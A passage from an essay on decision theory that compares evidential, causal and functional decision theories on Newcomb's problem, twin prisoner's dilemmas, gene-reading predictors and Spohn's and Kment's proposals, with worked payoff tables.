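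The two sides therefore agree about what each experiment would show but disagree about which one resembles a choice. A defender of CDT can add that the copy's choice is already fixed and the agent cannot change it. But in a deterministic world, the past also fixes the agent's own choice, and it still makes sense for the agent to deliberate. If the agent's own choice is relevant to its deliberation despite being fixed in advance, it is hard to see why the copy's choice should not be.

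This seems to me the best reply available to the critic of CDT, but it doesn't favour intervening on the output over conditioning on the act. TDT and FDT also involve impossible scenarios, because only one output is logically possible and an agent that compares several must imagine at least one impossible world. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that a TDT agent imagines worlds it doesn't yet know to be impossible, while a CDT agent imagines worlds it can already see are impossible.

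Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the CDT argument that defecting is better "whatever the copy does" also depends on these disputes. Saying that one option beats another with everything else held fixed requires a view about what to hold fixed. Defecting gains 1 if the agent holds its copy's choice fixed, but loses 4 if it holds fixed the fact that the choices match.

An agent does not always do best by running TDT. In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a reader used the same payoffs to construct a case where CDT does better. Someone submits a program to play against TDT programs, which can see its code. Each TDT program has an even chance of facing another TDT program or the submitted one. If the submitted program follows CDT, a TDT program's expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It therefore cooperates, and the CDT program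 gets 6, whereas a submitted TDT program would have received 5.

Yudkowsky replied that the case falls outside the problems TDT was originally meant for. The TDT programs respond to how the other program's decision depends on theirs, as well as to what it decides. The person who submits the program here chooses a procedure, and that choice can have effects that the procedure's output does not.

### Mechanised causal graphs

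The usual graph for Newcomb's problem has a vaguely defined node for the agent's "disposition". MacDermott and colleagues replace it using *mechanised causal graphs*, in which each ordinary variable has a second node for the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its parents. The mechanism for the agent's act is its decision rule. The prediction also has a mechanism, and an arrow runs from the decision rule to that mechanism because the predictor bases its prediction on how the agent decides.

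EDT conditions on the act. The act is then evidence about the decision rule, and therefore about the prediction and the money, which is why an EDT agent takes one box. CDT intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act is no longer evidence about the prediction. On their definition, FDT intervenes on the decision rule, so both the act and the prediction change. For simplicity, this definition has FDT choose a whole rule, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's formula sets only the rule's output on the actual input.

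An agent that intervenes on its rule instead of its act will one-box, even if it considers only ordinary physical causation. The predictor examined the agent's rule before filling the boxes, so the rule is a physical cause of the prediction. The 2009 LessWrong post *Decision theory: Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"* describes an agent that intervenes on its own "innards" in this way. The agent reasons that innards that made it take only the opaque box would also have led a predictor who scanned its brain to put the million in that box.

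When an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, its choice depends on which causal graph it uses. In a physical graph, the shared source code is a common cause of both players' decision rules. Changing how the code compiles in one machine changes only that player's rule, so the agent defects. In what MacDermott and colleagues call a logical-causal graph, an intervention changes how the code compiles in every machine. This adds an arrow from the agent's rule to its copy's rule, so the agent cooperates.

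Decision theories differ in how they calculate expected utility and in whether they are "updateless", meaning they choose a rule without conditioning on observations.

| Theory | Operation | Newcomb's problem | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on the act in a physical graph | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervene on the act in a logical graph | One box | Cooperate |
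| Updateless EDT | Condition on the rule | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on the rule in a physical graph | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on the rule in a logical graph | One box | Cooperate |

In updateful FDT, the agent still chooses an act, but the graph has an arrow from the act to the rule because choosing the act logically determines the rule.

The theories also need different kinds of knowledge. An EDT agent can learn its probabilities by recording what similar agents do and get when they face the same problem. A CDT agent needs the results of an experiment that assigns acts at random, and an updateless CDT agent needs one that assigns decision rules at random. An FDT agent needs to know what would happen if a piece of code gave a different result *wherever* it ran. Nobody can assign that at random, and MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we can't yet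 say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn this. They think FDT needs something like a formal theory of logical causality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that learning the structure of these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest using updateless EDT, which needs only correlations, to avoid the problem. They think it is probably an adequate substitute because it seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

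### Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing

Wolfgang Spohn also reaches one-boxing, but without logical causation. He argued in 1977 against assigning probabilities to one's own acts, and for decades he was, in his words, an "ardent two-boxer". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he defends one-boxing but claims to remain a causal decision theorist.

Spohn thinks the usual graph leaves out the decision. It has nodes for the act, the prediction and the winnings, but none for the agent's "decision situation", the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He calls a graph that includes this node reflexive. Eells had already added such a node, but in Eells's graph some unknown common cause influences both the decision situation and the prediction, so the tickle defence leads to two-boxing. Spohn instead makes the decision situation itself the common cause of the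 act and the prediction, with an arrow to each. An agent whose decision influences the prediction should decide on one box and then take it.

All the arrows in this graph run forward in time. Removing the decision node to recover the ordinary graph leaves an arrow from the act to the prediction, which Spohn calls a "shadow arrow". It indicates only that the act and the prediction have a common cause, though it looks like backward causation.

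Spohn finds the idea easier to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if she intends by midnight to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours, and a brain scanner will check her intention. She gets the money for intending, whether or not she drinks, so at noon she will have no reason to drink. Knowing this, she seems unable to form the intention. Spohn replies that the scientist asked her to *be decided* by midnight, which includes refusing to reconsider. The early decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Since the money outweighs a few hours of illness, she should decide to drink and then do so at noon without further thought.

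Spohn accepts evidential reasoning only when the agent's own decision situation produces the correlation between the act and something else. So if a gene causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, he thinks someone with the desire should smoke.

Timing makes Spohn's account harder to apply to Newcomb's problem than to the toxin puzzle. In the toxin puzzle, the agent knows about the offer before the scan, but in Newcomb's problem she may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has left. In that case, her decision can have influenced the prediction only if she was committed to taking one box all along, without having thought about it. Spohn admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. He compares the commitment to beliefs people hold without having considered them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. The comparison helps explain how she could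 already have been committed, but an agent who finds no such commitment in herself can still ask why she should leave the $1,000 behind.

FDT does not have this difficulty, because an abstract output has no date. The agent's procedure returns the same result on the same inputs whether she runs it today or the predictor worked out the result last week, so she need not have decided anything before the prediction. Unlike Spohn, however, defenders of FDT have to explain how an abstract fact can have consequences.

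The two theories can also disagree about what to do. Spohn imagines a desire to smoke that causes cancer directly, rather than through smoking. He concludes that a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. But an FDT agent who already has the desire treats it as an input to her decision procedure. Her cancer depends on the desire, whatever the procedure outputs, so she might as well smoke.

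Spohn also applies the reflexive approach to the prisoner's dilemma, arguing in *Dependency Equilibria* that mutual cooperation can be fully rational even when the players meet only once. MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between his theory and updateful FDT. But Spohn's account of Newcomb's problem relies on a single decision situation that causes both the act and the prediction. It does not carry over unchanged to two copies on different planets, because a physical graph of that case contains two decision situations, one for each copy, and neither causes the other.

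## Do conditioning on the output and intervening on it ever disagree?

In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on the output and intervening on it both give $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, because the prediction depends on the output. The two operations can disagree only if some fact affects the payoff and correlates with the output without depending on it. The obvious candidate is a cause of the output, such as a gene that influences how people choose.

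Let F stand for any such facts, and K for everything the agent knows about her procedure and inputs. Let u(a, F) be the value of returning a when F holds, averaged over whatever depends on the output. Summing over the possible values of F, the value of returning a is:

Conditioning: Σ P(F | output = a, K) × u(a, F)

Intervening: Σ P(F | K) × u(a, F)

The formulas differ only in the probability they use for F, so they give the same values unless the output would still be evidence about F after the agent has taken account of everything in K.

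Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, observe that FDT's formula looks just like CDT's, except that "upstream" means upstream of the agent's decision procedure. A prediction made by simulating the agent is upstream of the act but downstream of the procedure's output, while a gene is upstream of both.

### A predictor that reads a gene

FDT requires an agent to work out what would happen if her decision procedure returned something it doesn't return, and nobody has a full account of how to do this. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), who thinks CDT is probably correct, argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that she can't do it by asking what she would expect if she *learned* that the procedure returned "one box". The argument uses a case in which a gene correlates strongly with two-boxing and a predictor looks only at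 the gene. The agent's choice doesn't affect whether she has the gene.

Suppose half of all people carry the gene, and that 80% of carriers take both boxes, compared with 20% of everyone else. The predictor fills the opaque box for people without the gene and leaves it empty for carriers. So 80% of people who take one box lack the gene, compared with 20% of those who take both.

| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
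|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the output | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| Intervening on the output | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Conditioning on the output favours taking one box, while intervening on it favours taking both. Bentham's Bulldog objects that FDT isn't supposed to recommend one box here. If its followers decide by conditioning, their theory becomes updateless EDT, which recommends the act with the highest expected utility as judged at the start of time. It would also recommend against smoking in the smoking lesion problem, contrary to what Yudkowsky and Soares intended.

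A defender of FDT might let the agent consider only what her output indicates about the outputs of *other algorithms*. A lesion is not an algorithm, so she could ignore it. Bentham's Bulldog replies with a case where the lesion itself is harmless, but an algorithm checks for it and, if it finds one, damages the agent's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Smoking is now evidence of another algorithm's output, so with the numbers from the original problem, conditioning again favours abstaining. Intervening still favours smoking, because the other algorithm's output depends on the lesion and not on what her procedure returns.

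Will MacAskill raised a related worry about FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a physical process that inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT should then recommend taking both boxes. But suppose the money is there because somebody looks at the process, sees that it will make a person take one box, and fills that person's box. FDT would presumably switch to recommending one box, although adding a person to the causal chain seems a trivial change.

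The change is trivial if the extra person only reads the state of the process, as the lesion checker does. But it matters if the extra person works out what the other's procedure will return, because the money then depends on that output. MacAskill describes a spectrum of cases between these two and doubts that a tiny physical difference could change what it is rational to do. The formulas above don't determine where on this spectrum the money starts to depend on the output.

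Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs an account, not reducible to conditional probability, of how one algorithm's output affects another's, and doubts that there is one. People who condition don't need such an account, but they seem to have to accept the verdicts about the gene and the lesion. However, the 80% and 20% figures suit an agent who knows only which population she belongs to, and most agents know more about themselves than that.

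### How the gene could influence the choice

*Did EDT get it right all along?* (Treutlein, 2017) points out that it is often unclear how the hidden cause in these problems works. It could change an agent's utility function, the information available to her or the decision theory she follows. It could also interfere after she has decided.

Suppose the gene gives people a preference for taking everything on offer, and the proportions are the same as in the earlier craving example. An agent who notices this preference in herself assigns a 12.5% probability to the box being full, whichever output she supposes. Taking one box is worth $125,000 to her, and taking both is worth $126,000 plus whatever satisfying the preference adds. For an agent who knows she lacks the preference, the figures are $875,000 and $876,000. In both cases, conditioning agrees with intervening. They still disagree for an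 agent who can't observe her own preferences, like Demski's robots.

The gene could also work through inputs. Bentham's Bulldog mentions a predictor who checks whether the agent had a professor who two-boxed. The professor's influence reaches her procedure as memories of lectures and arguments. If she remembers the professor, she already knows what the predictor saw, and her output tells her nothing more about the prediction. MacAskill has a similar example in which Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. He objects that FDT would recommend two-boxing here, and in most other realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, because few predictors run anything like the agent's procedure. Conditioning also leads to two-boxing for anyone who knows whether she is Scottish, so this objection doesn't favour EDT over FDT.

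This defence relies on the agent's observations, which an updateless agent sets aside. She can still justify two-boxing if she evaluates a whole policy rather than a single act. Bentham's Bulldog defines updateless EDT as evaluating a single act from the start of time. On that definition, she asks what taking one box would indicate about a person with unknown memories, and the probabilities are again 80% and 20%. MacDermott and colleagues define a version that evaluates policies. A gene that works through inputs affects which part of the policy applies to her, not which policy she has, so always taking one box is worth $500,000 and always taking both is worth $501,000. Even if FDT did collapse into this version of updateless EDT, it would still recommend two-boxing here.

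### Genes that change the code

Suppose the gene determines which procedure a person runs, so that carriers tend to reason causally and other people evidentially. An agent who doesn't know how she reasons learns something about her genes from her output, so the disagreement in the table is real for her. If she has read her own code, the disagreement usually disappears. Everyone who runs the same deterministic code on the same inputs gets the same output, so among these people, taking both boxes can't be correlated with having the gene.

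The predictor also had to find out which choices go with which genes. Treutlein reports a comment by Wei Dai on a similar problem, Caspar Oesterheld's "Two-Boxing Gene". If the predictor learned the correlations from a study, agents who follow UDT could commit to taking one box, and the study would then find that their genes go with one-boxing. For these agents, the predictor's table depends on their output, so even intervening on it would favour taking one box.

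Treutlein designed a case to rule out this kind of dependence. A creator tosses a fair coin before making an agent. If it lands heads, the creator makes an agent that will take one box in this problem and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it lands tails, the creator makes an agent that will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. Conditioning on the output gives $1,000,000 for taking one box, because the coin must have landed heads, and $1,000 for taking both. The output doesn't affect the coin, so intervening on the output gives expected values of $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. Treutlein thinks the agent should take one box and that timeless decision theory wrongly recommends taking both.

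Self-knowledge might remove this disagreement too, depending on how the creator controls the choice. If the creator installs EDT after heads and CDT after tails, the agent can learn how the coin landed by checking which theory it follows. But if the creator works out what many different programs would return and picks one with the required output, the agent can read its own code and still learn nothing about the coin until it has finished deliberating. Its code depends on both the coin and what the candidate programs return, so knowing the code opens a path between the output and the coin. Conditioning and intervening therefore really do disagree in this case, and the disagreement doesn't depend on the agent being ignorant of its own preferences or inputs.

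It is harder to say who is right. Any program that returns "one box" always finds the box full, which supports Treutlein. But the average payout across the two results of the toss is $500,500 whatever any particular program returns, because the creator matches the program to the result of the toss. Treutlein accepts that an agent who cared equally about the agents created after heads and after tails should be indifferent.

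A commenter objected that the case separates the agent's choice from its intentions. Suppose the creator has already made some children, and gurus then teach them different decision theories. One of the children who learn EDT will have been made after tails, and will mysteriously take both boxes despite intending to take one. Treutlein replied that the creator could have made that child unable to find EDT convincing.

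Treutlein also considers a version in which the creator simulates the finished agent and fills the box according to the result. UDT would now probably recommend taking only one box, which Treutlein finds odd because the agent's choice is correlated with the money exactly as before. A defender of intervening can answer that the money now depends on the simulation, so the two versions differ in what would happen if the same program returned something else.

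### Interference after the decision

A gene that interferes after the agent has decided doesn't make conditioning on the output and intervening on it disagree, because the gene isn't upstream of the output. But it matters whether the agent evaluates her output or her act. Suppose that 20% of the time, whatever she decided, she takes both boxes if she has the gene and one box if she doesn't, and that she thinks she is equally likely to decide either way. The probability that she lacks the gene is 0.6 given that she *takes* one box and 0.4 given that she takes both. EDT applied to the act therefore values taking one box at $600,000 and taking both at $401,000.

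Given that she *decides* on one box, the probability that she lacks the gene is still 0.5. Deciding on one box is worth $500,100 and deciding on both $500,900. The difference is $800 rather than $1,000 because her decision has no effect a fifth of the time. Conditioning on the decision and intervening on it give the same figures.

Vivek Hebbar imagines an agent that reaches a conclusion by EDT but sometimes ignores it and acts on impulse. Whatever shapes the impulse can then give the final act strange correlations, even with the laws of physics. Hebbar claims that the agent should regard itself as deciding its conclusion, not its final movement. This resembles Ahmed's suggestion that an agent whose hand may slip is choosing what to try. Here the evidentialist has a good reason to treat the output as the decision variable without adopting FDT's interventions.

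### Could a logical fact be upstream?

Hebbar made this suggestion while asking more broadly whether EDT makes any wrong decisions once one accounts for the tickle defence, and whether it really differs from "logical EDT" or "logical CDT". By logical EDT he means EDT with a world model that includes logical uncertainty. Logical CDT would also treat some logical facts as upstream of others, and would not let an agent's decision change its beliefs about the upstream ones.

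Hebbar doubts that EDT and logical EDT are different theories. A model trained on past records to predict the consequences of acts would also learn about logical facts from those acts. Preventing this would take deliberate and rather strange design choices.

To separate logical EDT from logical CDT, Hebbar looked for a logical fact upstream of both a decision and something that ought to be irrelevant to it. His best attempt involves a law of physics that affects both whether an agent chews gum and how many planets there are. The unknown logical fact is how much weight the law gets in the Solomonoff prior, a mathematical rule that favors simpler hypotheses. Hebbar thinks the attempt fails because the law would affect gum-chewing through the impulses that evolution produced, so the agent should learn nothing more from its choice once it has accounted for what it knows about its own thinking.

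Unfinished calculations provide a more promising example. Suppose an agent can decline a bet and receive $6, or take it and receive $10 if a certain theorem is true and nothing if it is false. She gives the theorem a probability of 0.5. She knows that her procedure will work out whether the theorem is true before it returns an answer, and will bet only if it is. The theorem's truth therefore affects both her output and her payoff. If she conditions on her procedure returning "bet", the theorem is certain to be true, so betting is worth $10 and she should bet. If she instead intervenes to set the output to "bet", the theorem's probability stays at 0.5, so betting is worth only $5 and she should decline.

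This disagreement disappears if she acts on it, because betting now on the basis of the $10 figure from conditioning means skipping the check that made her output informative. Once she knows that she will choose by this comparison without checking the theorem, both methods value betting at $5, which is less than the $8 that checking first is worth on average. The example supports Hebbar's suspicion, provided the agent knows how she will finish deliberating. Conditioning could still mislead an agent who is wrong about that.

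The LessWrong sequence *CDT=EDT?* defends a similar view, that CDT and EDT are the same theory in the cases of most interest. A later post, *CDT=EDT=UDT*, describes this as the only coherent approach to counterfactuals that its author had any confidence in, mainly for lack of other proposals. The author later stopped endorsing the post's proposed direction but still endorsed most of its specific observations.

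### Paying for better news

In 1981, David Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because it recommends acts for the news they bring. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves it, since FDT also recommends taking one box and doesn't recommend acts for their news. They offer a new case instead.

John's captors privately toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is either red or green. The probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

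Imagine 2,000 prisoners in John's position, half of whom face torture.

| | Red lights seen after tails | Red lights seen after heads | Share seen after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Everybody pays | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

Given that he pays, John's probability of torture is 86.7% instead of 90%, so EDT recommends paying. But the captors torture 1,000 prisoners either way. Paying only produces more red lights, which makes each one a slightly weaker sign of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to add false warnings so that each warning is less worrying. John gets nothing for his dollar, so they also use the case against the argument that evidentialists end up richer.

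On one disputed view about memory loss, seeing red tells John only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture would then be the same whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore add a second coin that makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim. John can then never have the same experience twice, so the figures in the table hold whether or not that view is correct. They also describe a version with twins for readers who object to memory loss altogether.

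Treating John's output as the variable doesn't change EDT's recommendation. He is certain that he gives the same answer to every red light, so conditioning on the output also gives 86.7% and 90%. The tickle defence doesn't help either, because even if John knows all his preferences and every line of his procedure, the light connects his output to the coin. The light's colour in the second round depends on both the coin and whether he paid in the first. Fallenstein's email connected the output to the scandal in the same way.

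An FDT agent refuses to pay, because the coin doesn't depend on the output and FDT's formula doesn't condition on the light. But John would also refuse if he conditioned on his output before taking the light into account, since half the prisoners face torture whether or not they pay. And if he intervened on his output and only then updated on seeing red, he would get 86.7% and 90% again. He is tempted to pay because he updates on an observation that his output may have helped to produce. The case is therefore a strong objection to EDT as philosophers usually state it, but it gives little reason to prefer intervening on the output to conditioning on it.

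### When the past settles the act

Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that whether an agent should use EDT or CDT depends on whether "unaffected facts" settle what she will do. These are the truths that are not causally downstream of her decision, including the past and the laws of nature.

Kment starts from a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. An agent who is certain of determinism can raise her arm or keep it down. Her payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guaranteed that she would keep it down.

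| | Past and laws guarantee arm down | Past and laws do not guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

She can't change the past or the laws, and raising her arm is $9 better in each column, so CDT recommends raising it. But under determinism, she wins $1 if she keeps it down and loses $1 if she raises it, because in that case the past never guaranteed that she would keep it down. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down.

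According to Kment, CDT goes wrong by making her consider possibilities that contradict facts she is certain she can't affect. She should instead evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the unaffected facts. Let D be the claim that these facts settle whether she performs act A. The value of A is then

P(D | A is possible) × (EDT value of A given D) + P(not D | A is possible) × (CDT value of A given not D),

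where "possible" means compatible with the unaffected facts.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is certain of D should use the EDT figures, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and take one box. If she is certain that D is false and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, she should use $500,000 and $501,000 and take both. If she is unsure about D and gives it the same probability for both acts, she should take one box whenever that probability is above about 0.001.

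Kment considers the objection that this makes the agent's choice change too abruptly. Suppose she is certain that the past gives her eventual act a chance of 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The values of her two acts stay at $500,000 and $501,000, and jump to $990,000 and $11,000 only when she becomes certain that the past settles the act completely. Kment replies that the jump follows from two reasonable assumptions. The first is that the values depend on the probability of a full box, and the second is that she should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is possible. Assuming that an act is possible gives her no information about the box while both acts remain possible, but it gives her a great deal under determinism, because then only the act she will perform is possible.

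Defenders of CDT have other replies to such cases. Joyce argues that an agent has no real choice if the past and the laws settle her act, so she should evaluate her options as if they don't settle it. Kment responds with the case of someone who is nearly certain that determinism is true and can bet on it or against it. If she bets on it, she wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets against it, she loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning implies that she should bet against it, which seems wrong to Kment. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT against a related dilemma of Adam Elga's by treating the laws of nature as predictors and emphasising that an agent's evidence about her own decision can change what CDT recommends.

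Intervening on the output also gives Kment's answer to Ahmed's bet. Whether yesterday's universe guaranteed that a deterministic agent would keep her arm down depends on what her procedure returns on these inputs. She therefore loses $1 if the output is set to "raise" and wins $1 if it is set to "keep down". Unlike Kment's method, intervening on the output requires her to suppose that her procedure returns something it logically cannot.

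The two approaches also give different answers when a predictor reads a gene. Under Kment's formula, an agent who is certain of determinism should condition. She should then take one box if she doesn't know how the gene affects her, and both if she can already observe its effect on her preferences or inputs. If she intervenes on the output instead, she should take both boxes in either case.

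## What makes another process depend on the agent's procedure?

An agent that conditions on its procedure's output needs only probabilities. In a prisoner's dilemma, it estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate given each possible output, regardless of why the two are correlated. An agent that intervenes on the output also needs an account of what depends on it, because it holds everything else fixed. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes in this way, so she will defect even against a player who nearly always chooses as she does, unless that player's choice depends on her procedure's output.

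Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies what a calculator shows, her writing depends on the calculator, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. A coincidental similarity does not create this dependence. If the calculator in Paris is pink and another in Tokyo happens to be pink too, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

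Soares and Levinstein discuss two less obvious examples. In Death in Damascus, Death might look up the woman's location in an appointment book. They say that if she thinks the book is reliable, its entry depends on her procedure, even though the book runs no program. The entry is "Damascus" because her procedure returns "stay". In the other example, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT should take both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on what her procedure returns.

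The book and the eye-colour predictor could have equally good records, but a reliable book is right whether the agent stays or flees, while the eye-colour predictor expects every blue-eyed person to take both boxes and so is wrong about any who take only one. An agent who conditions also takes both boxes here because she already knows her eye colour, and she does the same when a predictor goes by her nationality. So neither the eye-colour example nor the nationality example shows what subjunctive dependence adds to probabilities.

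### Four possible criteria

Under the strictest criterion, sameness of code, another process depends on the agent's output only if it runs the same program. Sameness of function is less strict, because two programs can return the same output for every input while taking different steps. A provable link is weaker still, requiring only that someone who assumes the agent produces a certain output can prove what the other process does. Statistical correlation requires only that one output is evidence about the other.

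Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, turns Yudkowsky and Soares's informal remarks into a definition that relies on logical consequence. Proposition B subjunctively depends on proposition A if any of these holds:

- A and B describe physical events, and B's event causally depends on A's.
- A states what the agent's decision function returns on some input, and B follows logically from A.
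- A states what the decision function returns, and B describes the agent's physical act.

### Two calculators and two notations

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that prints a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator negates the sum, so the two machines compute different functions. If the sign marks *positive* numbers there, they compute the same function but display the result in different notation.

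MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is right. The same would be true of a predictor that simulates the agent. Whether the simulation ran her algorithm would depend on how somebody chose to interpret its symbols, and FDT would recommend taking one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

This is a good objection to using sameness of function as the criterion, but a weaker one to using a provable link. Anyone who knows how the two calculators work can convert one display to the other by changing the sign, whatever the sign means. Suppose the predictor's simulation shows "two" whenever the agent's procedure returns "one", and the predictor knows to reverse it. The opaque box is then full exactly when her procedure returns "one". She cares about the money, and its link to her output doesn't depend on how anyone labels the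 steps in between.

Soares and Fallenstein ask whether an agent could still recognise a copy of itself written in a foreign programming language. Suppose two players run the same program, but one version is in a language that swaps capital and small letters. Suppose also that the agent sits in a red room and the other player in a blue one, so that even their inputs differ slightly. The agent can still work out that they will choose alike:

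1. Suppose that her procedure returns "cooperate" in the red room.
2. Take the complete record of the steps it goes through, and swap "red" and "blue" throughout. If the code treats the two colours alike, this is a correct record of the procedure running in the blue room.
3. So the procedure also returns "cooperate" in the blue room.
4. Translation between the two languages never changes what a program does, so the other player cooperates.

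The same argument works for "defect", so she is choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. She can reason this way without knowing what her procedure will return. Checking for identical code would have missed the connection, and checking for identical functions would have revealed it only if the inputs were also the same, because a function can return different outputs for red and blue.

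MacAskill also worries that there could be too many connections. Most accounts of physical computation match a system's physical states to the steps of an algorithm, which can be done in many ways. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's procedure, supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy, and that difference could matter more than anything at stake in her decision. A defender of FDT can reply that a match counts only if someone could find it without first running the procedure. Changing a sign passes this test. Matching the economy to the procedure probably fails it, because pairing the procedure's steps and results with economic events requires knowing them first. The test is not a full theory of which matches count, but it rules out the most arbitrary ones.

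### An unfamiliar algorithm that usually agrees

Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program she knows almost nothing about. It uses a completely different algorithm from hers, but here it returns the same output as hers with probability 0.9. With the payoffs used earlier for two copies, conditioning on her output gives an expected value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 for defecting. If the other program does not depend on her output, defecting comes out better by 1 when she calculates by intervening on her output instead.

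Cooperating looks sensible, but it is hard to see how FDT could recommend it. One defence is that the agent needn't know how the other program works, as long as she is confident about what it would do if she cooperated and if she defected. Every decision theory can accept this, but they disagree about what "would do if she cooperated" means. A high chance that she and the program will make the same choice does not settle that disagreement.

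The answer depends partly on where the 0.9 comes from. Suppose it comes from a long record of games, half with friendly instructions and half with hostile ones. Each program independently cooperated in 95% of the friendly games and defected in 95% of the hostile ones. They therefore agreed in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of games. If the agent can see that her instructions are friendly, the other program will cooperate with probability 0.95 whatever her own program returns. Cooperating then has an expected value of 4.75 and defecting 5.75, so even EDT recommends defecting.

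The case is difficult only if the 0.9 still holds after she accounts for everything she knows. Perhaps both programs are imperfect attempts at the same sound reasoning, so supposing a different conclusion for one means supposing it for the other. Or the other program might compute her own function in a different way. FDT could recommend cooperating in either case, but she would need a reason beyond the 0.9 to believe one of these explanations.

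The table gives each criterion's verdict if she has no such reason.

| Criterion | Newcomb's problem, simulation with reversed symbols | Prisoner's dilemma, same program in another notation | Prisoner's dilemma, unfamiliar program that agrees 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code | Both boxes | Defect | Defect |
| Same function | Depends on how one reads the symbols | Cooperate | Defect |
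| Provable link | One box | Cooperate | Defect |
| Correlation | One box | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Defining dependence as correlation gives the most appealing verdicts here, but FDT cannot use that definition, because a gene-reading predictor's prediction would then also depend on the agent's output. Defining it as a provable link gives verdicts nearly as appealing and is closer to what FDT's defenders have in mind.

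### Two attempts at a formal method

One of Soares and Fallenstein's two attempts to formalise these connections was a "logical graph", which has nodes for algorithms as well as physical events and works like the graph in FDT's formula.

The method works if the graph is given, but Soares and Fallenstein could not say how to build one. The agent would have to identify algorithms from the physical processes that run them, and finding exact copies of its own algorithm would not be enough. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph needs arrows to the opponent's act from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. It is less clear what to draw when an opponent relies on an imperfect model of the agent, or when an algorithm correlates with the agent's without referring to it.

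Their other attempt is the proof search that wrongly recommended Med to an agent that always returns Low. It uses no graph and treats the whole environment as a program that contains the agent. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays against a copy of itself. The payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The search starts with the best outcome and finds no proof that either act yields 3, since the copy would make the same choice. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so the agent cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where the copy is or what language it is written in, because the proof accounts for both.

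Like Slepnev's agent, the search needs an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of a good decision rather than a practical program. The method also needs proofs of definite outcomes, which is a more serious limitation. Against the unfamiliar program, neither act provably leads to any particular payoff, so the search returns the act that comes first alphabetically, "cooperate". Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that a satisfactory general method exists, or even that it is meaningful to ask what would follow from a different output.

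### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

An agent that compares two outputs of a deterministic procedure has to suppose something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 = 7337. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible.

Schwarz raises several problems with such conditionals in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians suppose impossibilities in proofs by contradiction, such as the proof that there is no largest prime number, but they accept every consequence they can derive. If the agent did the same after supposing that her procedure gives an output it doesn't actually give, she could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square. As Barnett notes, this is a variant of the five-and-ten problem, and it would let FDT recommend any act.

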